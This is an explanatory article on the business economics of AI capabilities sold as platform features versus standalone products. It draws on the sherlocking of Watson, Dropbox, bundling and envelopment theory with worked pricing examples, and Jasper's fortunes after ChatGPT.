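# AI capabilities as features or standalone products, and what the difference means for startups

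## What it means to call an AI capability a feature

People use generative AI, which produces text, code or speech on request, in two main ways. Some pay for a separate AI product, as ChatGPT's subscribers do. Others get the same technology as a feature of software they already have, such as a button in a word processor, a summary above an email or a transcript after a phone call. Investors and founders have argued since ChatGPT came out in late 2022 over which will be the norm. If most AI capabilities become features of other companies' software, a startup that sells one of them on its own probably won't last, however good its work. The main evidence for standalone products is that a handful of AI companies already take in billions of dollars selling their products directly.

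The argument has its own vocabulary, and one humble capability, shortening a long document to a page, is enough to explain most of it.

A *feature* is a capability people get inside a larger product and do not buy separately. For example, Google builds its Gemini models into Docs, so a person can get a summary of a forty-page report without leaving the page or paying separately for it. A *standalone product* is a capability people choose, open and pay for on its own, such as a website that turns a student's PDFs into notes for ten dollars a month. If the website's owner has not trained a model and instead sends each PDF to OpenAI through an *API*, the interface through which one company's software calls another's, the website is also a *wrapper*, a product whose main capability comes from a rented model. People in the industry often use the word as an insult. OpenAI, like Anthropic and Google,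 is a *model maker*, a company that trains general AI models and sells access to them. It also competes with the website, because the student could paste the same document into ChatGPT.

A *platform* is a product that others build on or reach customers through, such as an operating system, an office suite or a search engine. When a platform owner or a model maker adds a capability that others sell separately, people usually call it *absorption*. Google is both a model maker and a platform owner, since it trains its own models and owns an office suite and a search engine.

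These words describe how customers get the software and what they pay for, not what it does. The summary may be identical in Docs and on the website. So one capability can be a feature in one market and a product in another. An office worker who wants the gist of a memo will take whatever summary is a click away. A litigation team with 200,000 pages of evidence needs each line of a summary tied to a page number, and it has a budget for that. A company can also sell the same capability in both forms. Dropbox, the file-storage company, offers its AI search tool Dash as a standalone product and also embeds it in its main service.

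### Watson and Dropbox

The quarrel is older than generative AI, and Mac developers long ago made a verb for losing it: "sherlocking".

Apple introduced Sherlock, its search program for the Mac, in 1998. In November 2001 Karelia Software, a small company run by Dan Wood, released Watson, which put film times, parcel tracking, eBay auctions and flight information in one window. It cost $29, according to Nieman Lab. Wood meant it to complement Sherlock. In May 2002 Apple gave Watson its award for the most innovative Mac OS X software and, on the same day, announced Sherlock 3, a free program that did much the same things. Wood counted nine of Sherlock 3's eleven tools as counterparts of his own, The Mac Observer reported that summer in *Watson Developer Speaks Out Against Apple; Plans Port To Windows*. Apple offered him a job on the Sherlock team, which he refused.

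Phil Schiller, Apple's marketing chief, replied that Sherlock had been an internet search-and-channels tool before Watson existed, so the new version was a natural evolution of Apple's own program. He added that Apple made about 10 of the more than 3,500 applications then available for Mac OS X. He had a point about Sherlock's history, since Sherlock 2 already sorted web searches into channels such as shopping. But that does not explain why Apple chose nearly the same services as Wood. The Hustle's *Sherlocking, explained* reports that Wood also remembers a phone call in which Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, compared developers like him to someone pumping a handcar along railway tracks that Apple owned.

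Whether Apple had copied Watson hardly mattered to Watson's sales. Once the Mac came with a similar program, few people had a reason to spend $29. Sales dried up, Sun Microsystems licensed the technology in 2004, and Wood stopped developing the Mac version that autumn. Apple replaced Sherlock in 2005 and retired it in 2007, so customers who lost Watson did not get a lasting substitute.

AI capabilities have since become features in the same way. In June 2024 Apple announced that the iPhone would record and transcribe calls for free. TapeACall, an app with millions of users, was charging $79.99 a year for call recording, and Apple's version could use parts of the phone's software that outside apps could not access. "If I was TapeACall, I'd be saying game over," Philip Shoemaker, a former App Store executive, said in Michigan Public's *Apple just made your app obsolete?* (2024). Grammarly,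 whose writing assistant also faced a new Apple rival, said demand usually rose when competitors arrived. Companies in that position have good reason to sound calm, because Apple also decides which apps the App Store carries.

The phrase at the centre of the debate comes from Steve Jobs, as Dropbox co-founder Drew Houston remembers it. In 2009 Jobs met Houston and his co-founder, Arash Ferdowsi, and raised the possibility of buying Dropbox for a nine-digit sum, according to MacTrast's *Dropbox Turned Down A Nine Digit Offer From Steve Jobs* (2011). They said no. "He said we were a feature, not a product," Houston recalled in a 2011 profile that Longreads excerpts. According to Houston's later account to Business Insider, Jobs reasoned that Dropbox controlled no operating system and would have to rely on risky distribution deals. In June 2011 Jobs unveiled iCloud, Apple's own storage service,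 and criticized Dropbox from the stage.

Dropbox reported revenue of $2.521 billion and net income of $508.4 million for 2025. Its market value in November 2026 was about $7.85 billion, based on figures in FinancialContent's *Dropbox (NASDAQ:DBX) exceeds Q3 2026 expectations* (2026). That is more than seven times any nine-digit offer, so refusing Jobs was clearly the better choice. But revenue fell 1.1% in 2025 and was flat in the third quarter of 2026, at $637.3 million. Of Dropbox's more than 700 million registered users, 18.08 million pay, or about one in forty.

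Matt Rogers (2026), in *I worked with Steve Jobs at Apple*, attributes Dropbox's survival to the team workflows, electronic signatures and cross-platform software it added around file storage. Apple had little motive to build software that worked well on rival platforms. If Rogers is right, Jobs correctly predicted that plain file-syncing would become a feature but was wrong that Dropbox had to fail as a result. It is harder to say whether free storage from Apple and Google also explains why Dropbox stopped growing, since a nineteen-year-old software company can run out of new customers anyway.

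### Distribution against innovation

Alex Rampell's *Distribution vs. Innovation* (2015), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, contains the most quoted general statement of the problem. Rampell argues that every contest between a startup and an *incumbent*, a company that already has the customers, depends on "whether the startup gets distribution before the incumbent gets innovation." *Distribution* here means the existing ways of reaching customers, such as installed software, default settings, contracts and sales staff.

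Rampell's example is TiVo, which in 1999 sold one of the first boxes that could pause and record live television. TiVo depended on cable companies for both programmes and customers. It could have partnered with a cable company, which would have taken most of the money. It could have sold itself to one, but at a low price, because a buyer such as Comcast would put no value on TiVo's revenue from Comcast's competitors. Rampell thought the usual outcome was that the cable company builds a worse recorder and wins anyway because its box is already under the television. By 2015 TiVo was worth less than $1 billion, although it had collected more than $1.6 billion in patent settlements.

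Rampell had made the same mistake. His company TrialPay placed offers around the checkout pages of online shops, and it earned more per customer than payment processing did. But shops looked for payment processing first, and their processors could add offers later. Rampell eventually sold TrialPay to Visa, and he concluded that companies should own the boring product customers start with. For a company selling document summaries, that product is the word processor, or whatever else already holds the documents.

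In this account, it matters how quickly the platform owner responds. Apple announced its answer to Watson about six months after Watson went on sale, but Dropbox had most of two years between the meeting with Jobs and the unveiling of iCloud, and used that time to sign up people on Windows as well as Mac.

### What renting a model changed

Before generative AI, an incumbent that wanted a startup's capability had to build it, which could take years, or buy the startup. Now it can rent a strong model through an API and add a decent summary button in weeks. The startup gets the same access on the same day. In Rampell's terms, the startup is racing to get distribution before the incumbent gets the innovation. The incumbent's half of that race has become much shorter, and it is not obvious that the startup's half has. Casey Accidental's *On Platform Shifts and AI* supports this with historical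 examples. The web came before search engines became the main way to find websites, and mobile apps came before Facebook's advertisements became the main way to sell them. AI arrived without a new distribution channel, so its products have to reach customers through existing channels, where incumbents are strongest.

The other change is that a startup's supplier can also be its competitor. When a startup builds an assistant on OpenAI's API and OpenAI builds one too, both are customers of the same model, as Invisible Technologies describes it, but OpenAI also owns the model, sets its price and decides what comes next. The startup pays OpenAI a profit margin on each summary, a cost OpenAI doesn't have. Studio Alpha's *Incumbents kill startups sometimes* adds that a model maker can immediately put a new capability in front of millions of people who already use its assistant.

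Studio Alpha considers ChatGPT and its rivals a channel already, while Casey Accidental says ChatGPT was "not it", at least not yet. If ChatGPT does become the place where people go to find software, startups will have their new channel, but it will belong to a company that competes with them.

In April 2024, Harry Stebbings, who hosts a podcast for venture investors, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was avoiding startups that build applications on top of AI models because OpenAI's launches kept wiping them out. In the transcript, 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, Altman replies that founders were following one of two strategies. Some assumed that models would stay about as good as they were and built small products to make up for what was missing, while others assumed that models would keep improving at the same pace. He thought 95% of the world should bet on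 improvement but that many startups had done the opposite, and he warned those startups, "we're going to steamroll you."

Summarization is an example. Early models could read only a few thousand words at a time, so a startup could earn money by splitting a long PDF into pieces, summarizing each and combining the results. A later model that can read the whole PDF removes the need for that work, even if OpenAI never considered the startup. Altman also said that a "giant set" of startups would benefit from better models, though people repeat this part of his answer less often. Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggested that investors ask founders whether a hundredfold improvement in the model would excite them.

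Jobs's point to Dropbox was about who controls access to customers, while Altman's was about whether the product will still be needed. A startup can pass Lightcap's test and still lose to a summary button in Docs. Altman was not neutral either, since OpenAI earns money when startups build on its models, and founders who plan around its next release are good customers. Elsewhere in the interview he predicted that the lasting advantage would lie with the model most personalized to its user and connected to the rest of that person's life. Such a model would be a consumer product that customers find hard to leave, and this put OpenAI in competition with many of the companies it was advising.

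### The two positions in 2026

The strongest version of the absorption thesis is that a capability built mainly on a general model will end up inside an assistant, an office suite or an operating system, whose owner gets the model at cost and already has the users. Each new model also removes some of the shortcomings that startups are paid to fix. Invisible Technologies, which sells AI services to businesses, expects the model makers' advantage to keep growing, because they can also see in aggregate what millions of people use their products for. Invisible has a commercial interest in this view, since businesses that give up on off-the-shelf wrappers are potential customers.

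The Inktelligence's *The AI Lab Wars Are Not Your Problem* reports that Darren Mowry, a vice president at Google, warned in February 2026 that wrappers and "aggregators" had their "check engine light" on. Aggregators offer several companies' models through one interface. Google rents models to such companies and also competes with them.

Rogers, writing in May 2026, is the most useful of the three because he says which products are in danger. He worked on the first iPhone under Jobs and watched operating-system updates put other companies out of business. The products that failed, he writes, served a single purpose and ran on platforms their makers did not own. They were small enough to bundle, and they lacked network effects (a product growing more valuable as more people use it), another route to customers, or deep ties to the customer's operations. He expects scores of AI startups to fail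 in the same way. He also thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cannot redesign how every hospital, insurer and law firm works, and that startups willing to do so will thrive. Rogers invests in early-stage companies and runs Mill, a business he built on the kind of vertical integration he recommends.

*Notes on AI Apps in 2026*, from Andreessen Horowitz, which also published Rampell's essay, states the opposing thesis most clearly. It forecasts that AI applications and AI models will grow further apart. A good application coordinates several leading models, has an interface designed for one trade, and includes a great many smaller functions, which have become cheap to build now that AI writes code. On this view the rented model is one component, and owning it gives a model maker only a modest head start on the rest. The large companies are also more constrained than they look. Google has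 made commitments to regulators about how far it will come between users and the web, and OpenAI competes in so many markets that it cannot give each its full attention. Andreessen Horowitz makes its money when startups become valuable, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

Self-interest influences all of these statements, but the positions are closer than the slogans suggest. Rogers and Andreessen Horowitz would both steer an investor away from the ten-dollar PDF website, and both like specialized software that does far more than call a model. They disagree about how much a startup has to build around a rented model before it is safe. Rogers wants the product embedded in the customer's approvals, compliance and reporting, so that it is hard to remove. Andreessen Horowitz thinks a well-made specialist application may be enough, as long as the model makers are too busy to copy it. A product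 such as Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, falls between the two standards. It is much more than a thin wrapper, but its customers could replace it in an afternoon.

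## Why a platform can afford to give a capability away

Economists have long asked who profits when a small company has a good idea that larger companies can copy. How much a startup has to build around a rented model is a new form of that question. The answers economists worked out between the 1980s and the 2000s also explain why a company would spend money on a capability and then charge nothing for it.

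### EMI and the hospitals

EMI, a British company better known for its records, introduced the CAT scanner to the United States in 1973. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield had invented the machine, which produces cross-sectional images of the body, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in October 1979. By then EMI had lost the market. Technicare overtook it in 1978, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. EMI's scanner business collapsed, which led to the company's rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries in 1979.

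The economist David Teece's *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) offers a theory of such cases, which he revised in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, with EMI as the leading example. If patents or secrecy stop others from copying an idea, as with the formula for Coca-Cola, the inventor can take its time and still profit. If copying is easy, competitors soon sell much the same thing, and the profit goes to whoever owns the *complementary assets*, the other things customers need along with it. Once EMI's scanner was on sale, GE and Technicare could take one apart and copy its main features. Hospitals also needed people to train their staff and service the machine, and GE and Technicare had those people while EMI did not.

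An AI startup looks weak on this account because competitors can imitate its prompts and interface and rent the same model. But Teece also distinguishes assets that many suppliers offer, which a company can safely rent, from specialized ones that few control. Several companies rent out good models, but far fewer own the programs where offices keep their documents, so distribution is the startup's bigger problem. Teece advised companies to buy or build the scarce asset before imitators could, though few startups can buy an office suite. He also warned that a partner who supplies the asset may learn enough to become a competitor.

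Teece's theory explains why the company that already has the customers wins, but it doesn't explain why that company would charge nothing. GE, for example, charged hospitals for its scanners.

### A note-taking tool against a free one

Suppose users value a note-taking tool at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10 a month, and ignore costs for now. A startup selling the only such tool earns the most by charging $5. Half of users would buy at that price, so the startup earns $2.50 a month per potential user. At $4 or $6 it would earn $2.40.

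Now an office suite that all these people already have adds a free version that is 80% as good. A user who values the startup's tool at $10 can get $8 worth of it for free, so she will pay at most $2 for the startup's version. The startup can't sell to anyone at $5. Its best price falls to $1, which the same half of users will pay, so it earns $0.50 per potential user.

The startup's revenue has dropped by 80%, though it has not lost a single customer. A company in this position could truthfully announce that it had kept its users despite a free competitor, so such announcements don't show that revenue has held up. The price the startup can charge now depends on the gap between the two versions, and each percentage point by which the suite's engineers close that gap costs the startup another two and a half cents per potential user.

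In practice the free version won't be 80% as good for everybody. Some users will have needs it doesn't meet at all, like the litigation team that needs page references. If those users are less than a quarter of the market, and their valuations are spread like everyone else's, the startup still earns more by cutting its price to a little over $1 and selling to both groups. If they are more than a quarter, it earns more by keeping the price at $5 and selling only to them.

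### Why the suite's owner does not miss the money

The suite's owner could have charged for its note-taker too. With no competitors, it would earn the most from a tool 80% as good by charging $4, which would bring in $2.00 per potential user. Giving up that revenue makes sense because of *bundling*, or selling several things together for one price.

The standard account is Bakos and Brynjolfsson's *Bundling Information Goods*. Suppose a suite consists of one word processor, which users also value at anywhere from $0 to $10, and that how much a user values the word processor is unrelated to how much they value the note-taker. If the owner sells the word processor and a full-quality note-taker separately at $5 each, it takes in $5.00 per potential user. If it sells them only as a pair, its best price is about $8.16, two-thirds of users buy, and it takes in $5.44. The gain comes from users who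 value one product much more than the other. Someone who values the word processor at $9 and the note-taker at $1 would pay $5 for the word processor if the products were sold separately, but pays $8.16 for the pair.

The more products a bundle contains, the more the differences in how much people value each one cancel out. With 100 such products, most people value the whole set at close to $500, so most will accept a single price a little below that. Bakos and Brynjolfsson show that the seller of a bundle this size can collect at least 79% of the total value that users place on the products, compared with 50% from selling them separately. As the bundle grows further, the seller's share approaches 100%, so users often benefit less from a "free" feature than they appear to.

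A feature added to a subscription doesn't need to earn revenue of its own, as long as it makes the subscription worth a bit more or a bit harder to cancel. A seller can make more money from a poor product inside a bundle than from a better product outside it.

A single bundle works less well when some customers, such as businesses, value every product more highly than others do, because the differences no longer cancel out. The seller then has to offer separate bundles at separate prices. Products that a few people want very much also do better outside the bundle. Cable companies put hundreds of films into a subscription but sold prize fights individually, since a small number of viewers would pay a great deal for them. A summary tool for litigators is more like the prize fights, because it has few potential buyers but they would pay a lot for it.

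*Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (1999), a companion paper by Bakos and Brynjolfsson, examines how bundling affects a seller's rivals. A company that already sells a bundle can add one more information product, take most of the market from a specialist and even drive it out of business. It can also discourage newcomers whose product is better or whose costs are lower. That prospect gives specialists less reason to create new markets and bundlers more. These findings assume that serving an extra customer costs almost nothing.

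### The bundle as a barrier

Until 2004 most economists treated bundling as a way to get more money out of existing customers. In *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, Nalebuff (2004) argued that a company gains much more from the protection bundling gives it against new competitors. A company that is strong in two products can bundle them to make it harder for a newcomer with only one to compete, without charging a low price for either.

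Suppose now that nobody has the suite yet, and that its owner sells the office programs and an equally good note-taker only as a pair, for $10. A user who values the office programs at $8 is in effect paying $2 for the note-taker, so the startup will win her only if it charges $2 or less. If the owner sold the note-taker separately for $5, the startup could keep all its customers by charging a few cents less. Against the bundle, the same price keeps only the people who care little for the office programs, and the startup's share of the market falls from a half to a quarter.

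The advantage of bundling grows with the number of products, at least when they work together. Nalebuff (2000), in *Competing Against Bundles*, found that a company with four or more such products earns more by bundling them than by selling each one separately. He thought this helped explain how Microsoft Office beat established rivals in each of its categories.

Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2007), in *Platform Envelopment*, applied the same reasoning to platforms. They use *envelopment* to mean that a platform owner enters a neighbouring market by adding that market's product to its own bundle and relying on the users the two have in common. In 1998 RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for software that streamed audio and video. It gave its player away and made its money selling server software to media companies. Microsoft put a free player into Windows and included free server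 software, the product Real charged for, in Windows NT Server. Microsoft's player was not much better than Real's, but Real rapidly lost share.

Economists of the Chicago school had long objected that a monopolist gains nothing from bundling, because customers will pay only so much for the whole package however the seller splits the price. Eisenmann and colleagues respond by citing Michael Whinston, who showed that the objection holds only if the second product's market is perfectly competitive, the product has no economies of scale, and nobody can use it without the monopolist's product. Real's market met none of these conditions. Real had market power, its product grew more valuable as more people used it, and it also ran on Macs.

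Eisenmann and colleagues expect envelopment to work best on an add-on to the platform's own product that most of the platform's users want. A summary button in a word processor fits that description fairly well, but a specialist tool that one suite user in fifty would open does not. The suite's owner could not cover the cost of such a tool by raising the price for everyone, so the tool would have to be very cheap to provide.

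They also collected 42 cases of attempted envelopment, and the results are less alarming than the theory. They judged that, as of 2010, the attacker had largely or fully displaced its target in four cases. In 30, the attacker entered the market but the target kept its position, and in eight the attack had failed or was going badly. They did not choose the cases as a statistical sample, and some of their judgments are out of date. AOL's instant messenger, which they counted among the targets that kept their position, has since closed. They put TiVo in the same group, but Rampell used it as his example of a startup that lost, because a company can survive the platform owner's arrival and still miss out on most of the money.

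A platform owner may give a capability away to sell more of the platform and depend less on outside developers. *Platform Envelopment and Network Effects*, by Allen, Chandrasekaran and Gretz, examines game consoles that took over the job of another device, such as a DVD player. Demand for those consoles rose, and it depended less on how many games were available.

Corporate buyers also have reason to prefer a bundle. In *AI's Bundling Moment*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) argues that with new models arriving every 42 days, buyers cannot keep choosing the best tool for each job and would rather have one supplier they can trust for several years. Tunguz describes AI startups becoming bundlers themselves in response. The legal AI company Harvey now sells to tax and other professional firms, and ElevenLabs has expanded from synthetic speech into customer-service agents and music.

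### When an extra user costs money

Bundling theory was written for products like films and spreadsheets, which cost almost nothing to supply to one more person. With generative AI, the owner pays an *inference cost*, the computing cost of running a model, each time someone uses it. Suppose that in the note-taking example this is $0.60 per user per month for both the startup and the suite.

| The startup's situation | Best price | Share of users who buy | Monthly profit per potential user |
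|---|---|---|---|
| Only tool, no inference cost | $5.00 | 50% | $2.50 |
| Only tool, $0.60 inference cost | $5.30 | 47% | $2.21 |
| Free rival, no inference cost | $1.00 | 50% | $0.50 |
| Free rival, $0.60 inference cost | $1.30 | 35% | about $0.25 |
| Rival charges $0.60, $0.60 inference cost | $1.60 | 50% | $0.50 |

The 60-cent inference cost took 12% of the startup's profit when it had the market to itself, but takes half when it competes with a free rival. The startup can add only 30 cents to its price, so it absorbs the other 30 cents and also loses customers. Its *gross margin*, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, drops from 89% to 54%. If the free version reaches 94% of the startup's quality, even the keenest user will pay no more than 60 cents for the difference, so the startup cannot charge more than the model costs to run.

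The suite's owner also pays for inference, but it can spread the cost. Serving the 65% of people who use the free version costs it $0.39 per potential user. It can add that to everyone's subscription, so the startup's own customers help pay for the competing product, or treat it as the cost of keeping customers. If it earns $13 a month from each subscriber, the feature pays for itself by retaining three in every hundred who would otherwise have left.

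In the last row of the table, the suite's owner charges users the 60 cents when they use its version. Users then pay that cost whichever tool they choose, and the startup's profit goes back to $0.50. So a separately priced AI add-on, which is how Microsoft and Google first sold their office assistants, is much easier to compete with than the same assistant included in the subscription. A suite owner that also makes the model has two further advantages, because it pays less for inference than the startup does and could worsen the startup's access to the model.

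Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculated how high the cost can go before bundling stops making sense, assuming the amounts people would pay for a product are evenly spread. For a $10 product like the note-taker, the limit is about $1.40 a user in a bundle of two and about $4.10 in a very large bundle. Sixty cents is well below both limits. But if 99% of customers have no use for the product, even a cost of four cents makes bundling a mistake.

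That last figure assumes the seller pays for every product in every bundle, whether or not the buyer uses it, but an AI feature mostly costs money when someone uses it. If the 99% never do, the limit returns to about $4.10 for each person who does. It drops again if the software runs the model for everyone unprompted, for example by putting a summary on top of every email.

Heavy users are the more serious exception. One person may want three summaries a month while another has an AI agent working all day. When neither pays by use, neither has a reason to stop once a summary is worth less than it costs to produce. The owner can then limit usage, charge extra or switch to a cheaper model, and each of these helps the startup compete. If such a change cuts the free version from 80% to 60% as good as the startup's, the startup's revenue before inference costs doubles, from $0.50 to $1.00 per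 potential user.

Inference costs also give startups more reason to focus on specialists. If inference were free, the startup in the example would need at least a quarter of its market to have needs the suite could not meet before serving only those users became more profitable. At an inference cost of 60 cents a user, the threshold falls to about one in seven.

### Amazon, Android and Google Photos

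Well before generative AI, researchers studied what happens when platform owners compete with the companies that depend on them. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) examined Amazon, which runs a marketplace for outside sellers and also sells goods itself. Within ten months, Amazon had begun selling 3% of a large set of products that only outside sellers offered at the start. It favoured products with higher sales and better reviews, so the risk to a successful seller was greater than 3%. It tended to avoid products that took sellers more effort to grow, such as those that buyers ask many questions about.

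Zhu and Liu then compared the products Amazon had entered with similar ones it had not. Demand was higher and shipping was cheaper where Amazon had entered, and the affected sellers became less inclined to expand on the site. Customers gained and sellers were discouraged, roughly as the theory predicts. But Amazon charged for these goods, so the study provides a lot of evidence about which products a platform owner picks and little about the effect of a price of zero.

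Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied app developers on Google's Android platform. When the threat of Google entering their market increased, developers put less work into the apps at risk, raised their prices and moved their effort elsewhere. Zhu and Wen (2021) consider the overall effect on welfare ambiguous because Google may have pushed developers into less lucrative areas but may also have stopped them from building redundant apps.

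The higher prices are consistent with the note-taking example, where the startup's price collapses, because Wen and Zhu measured how developers responded to the threat of a free version, before it arrived. A developer who expects to lose a market next year has good reason to charge more this year and stop investing, but no longer has that choice once the free version is available.

The study of Google Photos had the opposite result. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) used the photo app's 2015 release on Android as a natural experiment. In a random sample of 6,620 apps, the researchers compared photography apps with similar apps that the release did not affect. In the published version, they estimated that Google's entry made major updates 9.6% more likely. Developers also released more new photography apps, although several existing models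 had predicted that they would retreat.

Foerderer and colleagues considered two explanations. Developers might have had to improve their apps just to keep their position, or Google's launch might have drawn attention to photography apps in general, so that more people looked for them. Their later analysis supports the second explanation. It probably also helped that Google Photos is mainly for storing and organizing pictures, which leaves plenty for a camera or editing app to do.

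Even so, more updates may not bring in more money. Suppose the startup in the note-taking example makes its tool 10% better. If it has no competitor, its revenue rises from $2.50 to $2.75 per potential user. If it competes with the free version, its revenue rises from $0.50 to $0.75. The gain is 25 cents either way, but against the free version it raises revenue by half. A developer in that position might work harder and still earn much less than before the free version appeared. Foerderer and colleagues counted updates and new apps, so their result is compatible with developers earning either more or less.

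The three studies differ in what the platform owner did and in what the researchers measured. *App Store Marketplace Competition* (2023), a later paper by the economist Peter Wang and his co-authors, compared the two app stores using monthly data from the research firm Sensor Tower. It found that new apps from Apple had positive effects on outside developers, while new apps from Google reduced the number of people using developers' apps on Android. The researchers could not tell from the data whether either company had favoured its own apps in its store. In *Friends or foes* (2019), a survey of the field, Zhu concluded that the effect on outside companies varies by setting and that platform owners have motives besides taking the profit.

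AI startups probably resemble the developers Wen and Zhu studied more than the makers of photography apps. Few people in 2026 still need Google or Microsoft to draw their attention to AI summaries, so the effect that helped those apps is likely to be weak.

### Opening the gates and closing them

Platform owners change their rules, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. Balfour, in *How To Navigate The AI Distribution Shift*, describes a cycle that he thinks every successful distribution platform has gone through. First, several companies compete for a new market, and one finds an advantage that others will struggle to copy. For AI assistants, Balfour expects this to be the context and memory an assistant builds up about each user. The leader then gives outside developers free access to its users, because their products strengthen that advantage. Once its position is safe, it restricts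 that access. Developers have to pay for the reach they used to get free, their share of revenue shrinks, and the platform owner turns the most successful outside products into its own features.

Balfour argues that staying off a platform doesn't protect a company, because it loses ground to competitors that join. He says this is why HubSpot, which sells marketing software, connected its product to ChatGPT despite the risk of losing its direct relationship with users. He advises companies to join early, bet on one platform and use the period when it is open to build something that can survive without it.

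Zhu recounts how Meerkat, an app for broadcasting live video to Twitter followers, vanished after Twitter bought a competitor, Periscope, and cut off Meerkat's access to the data on who followed whom. Intel, by contrast, supplied the processors for a whole industry and tried not to compete with the companies that built devices around them, according to Zhu and Liu. Those companies had to make costly investments that were useful only with Intel's chips, and they would have stopped if they had expected Intel to take the profits. Outside sellers on Amazon risk much less, and Amazon competes with them more freely.

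Intel is a problem for Balfour's claim that the closing phase is "inevitable once platforms achieve market dominance", because a single dominant platform that stayed open would refute it. But the claim can be tested only if dominance is defined in advance. Otherwise, its defenders could say that any platform that stays open isn't dominant yet. A fair test would set a threshold, such as having most of the users in a market for three years running, and then track the three things Balfour says will change: free reach, the revenue split and the absorption of successful outside products. If all three held steady for five more years without a regulator requiring it, he would be wrong.

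Intel's example suggests a narrower claim, that owners close their platforms when they no longer need outsiders to invest. Whether the owner of an AI assistant needs that investment would depend on what developers have to build. OpenAI has little to lose by competing with companies that connect their products to ChatGPT if the connection takes a few days' work, but it has a reason to leave them some of the profit if the work takes a year and is useless anywhere else.

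## Writing assistants: Jasper after ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, one of its API customers was Jasper, a startup in Austin, Texas, that sold AI-written marketing copy. Jasper had announced $125 million in new funding six weeks earlier.

### Selling GPT-3 to marketers

Jasper's founders, Dave Rogenmoser, Chris Hull and John Philip Morgan, had run into the feature problem at their previous company, Proof, which made a widget that showed a website's visitors what other people were buying. Its growth stalled in 2020, and a profile by Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Proof, mentions a persistent "feature-not-a-product challenge".

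Late that year they got early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Rogenmoser, a trained copywriter, held a webinar where he offered marketers a $1,000 tool that would write their ads but did not exist yet. Forty-four people paid, according to Cromwell's *Hay Bales, Head Starts, and Hard Calls*, a 2025 history published by HubSpot, one of Jasper's investors. The product went on sale in January 2021.

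GPT-3 was awkward to use directly. It continued whatever text it received, so getting a usable advertisement meant writing a prompt with the right instructions and a few good examples. Jasper wrote these prompts in advance for each kind of copy. A customer picked a template such as "Facebook ad" and filled in a form with the product, audience and tone. Jasper inserted the answers into its prompt, sent it to OpenAI and showed the customer the resulting drafts.

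Jasper charged by the number of words generated each month. Most customers paid about $80 a month, according to Contrary Research, four times what ChatGPT's paid version would cost. Within a year of launch, Jasper's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) had reached $42.5 million, according to *Jasper*, a report by Sacra, which estimates the finances of private companies. Asplund's *AI writing goes enterprise*, also for Sacra, puts the figure for November 2022 at $72 million, with a gross margin of 60%. Copy.ai, which sold a very similar product, was at $10 million. Many early customers of both were freelancers who were not native English speakers and resold the copy at a markup on sites such as Upwork. Small businesses followed. Neither group had much reason to stay, since they were done with the software once they had pasted the text elsewhere.

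*Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round* (Rogenmoser, 2022) reported a $1.5 billion valuation and more than 70,000 paying subscribers. It also introduced a Chrome extension that let people use Jasper, which had no word processor of its own, inside Google Docs, Gmail and most other websites.

### The year after ChatGPT

Rogenmoser learned about ChatGPT from a Slack channel that Jasper shared with OpenAI, and arranged a call with Sam Altman. According to Rogenmoser's account, which The Information reported that December, Altman promised that ChatGPT would not stay free, because each query cost OpenAI a few cents. He also said, "We're not trying to go and compete with our partners." OpenAI introduced a $20 subscription within months but kept the free version.

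Jasper's management does not seem to have expected a collapse. In January 2023, when ChatGPT was already very popular, it told investors that annualized revenue would reach $140 million by the end of the year, nearly double the 2022 level. (Contrary Research gives the target date as the end of 2022, which must be an error because the forecast was made in 2023.) That summer Jasper cut the forecast by at least 30%, to $98 million or less. Voicebot's *Jasper AI Laying Off Staff 9 Months After $125M Raise* reports that in July the company laid off an undisclosed number of employees, from a staff of slightly more than 150 a few months before. On 28 September, Jasper (2023) announced that Timothy Young, a former president of Dropbox, would replace Rogenmoser, who became chairman.

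The next day The Information reported, citing former employees, that Jasper had cut the internal value of its common shares by 20%, as summarized in Best of AI's *Jasper, an Early Generative AI Winner, Cuts Internal Valuation as Growth Slows* (2023). Companies use this kind of valuation to price employees' share options. Contrary Research takes 20% off $1.5 billion to get $1.2 billion for the whole company, but this estimate is rough at best because investors' shares usually carry rights that common shares lack.

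Jasper had just cut its forecast and its staff when Rogenmoser stepped aside, so it was not in its prime. The founders nonetheless told Cromwell that he did so from a position of strength and that revenue was strong. They may well have preferred starting companies to running them.

### Which revenue figures to believe

Since then, Jasper has announced growth rates and customer counts but not total revenue. Other websites have published revenue figures that contradict one another, and most of the confusion comes from two of them. Latka's *Jasper AI* is an entry in a database that mixes figures from companies with its own estimates, and Moraru's *Jasper AI* (2026) is a profile on a public relations site.

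| Figure | Date | Origin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $72 million, annualized | November 2022 | Asplund | Estimate; fits Jasper's prices and subscriber count |
| $98 million or less, annualized | End of 2023 | Jasper's reduced forecast, via Contrary Research | The company's own expectation, second-hand |
| $120 million | November 2023 | Latka | Conflicts with that forecast |
| $126 million or $130 million | 2023 | Sacra | Scenarios projected from 2022, not results |
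| $55 million | 2024 | Moraru | No origin; discard |
| $88 million | June 2025 | Latka | Possible, but unsupported |
| About $180 million | 2026 | Moraru | Projection with no origin; discard |

Latka credits Jasper with 825 employees in November 2023, a few months after Voicebot counted about 150, and still lists Rogenmoser as chief executive. Its figure for the average customer's spending, $880 a year, is its $88 million in revenue divided by its 100,000 customers, so it can't confirm the revenue figure. Moraru calls the 2024 figure of $55 million a 54% decline, which implies a starting point of about $120 million, so the size of the decline also depends on Latka's doubtful number. Moraru also moves Young's appointment to June 2024. YesPress reports a funding round in October 2025 at $1.7 billion, but Jasper's blog, which covered a podcast sponsorship that month, has no post about a round.

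Jasper had annualized revenue of $70 million to $80 million when ChatGPT came out, and was probably below $100 million a year later. Asplund describes 2023 as flat or down for both Jasper and Copy.ai. There is no reliable revenue total for 2024 onwards.

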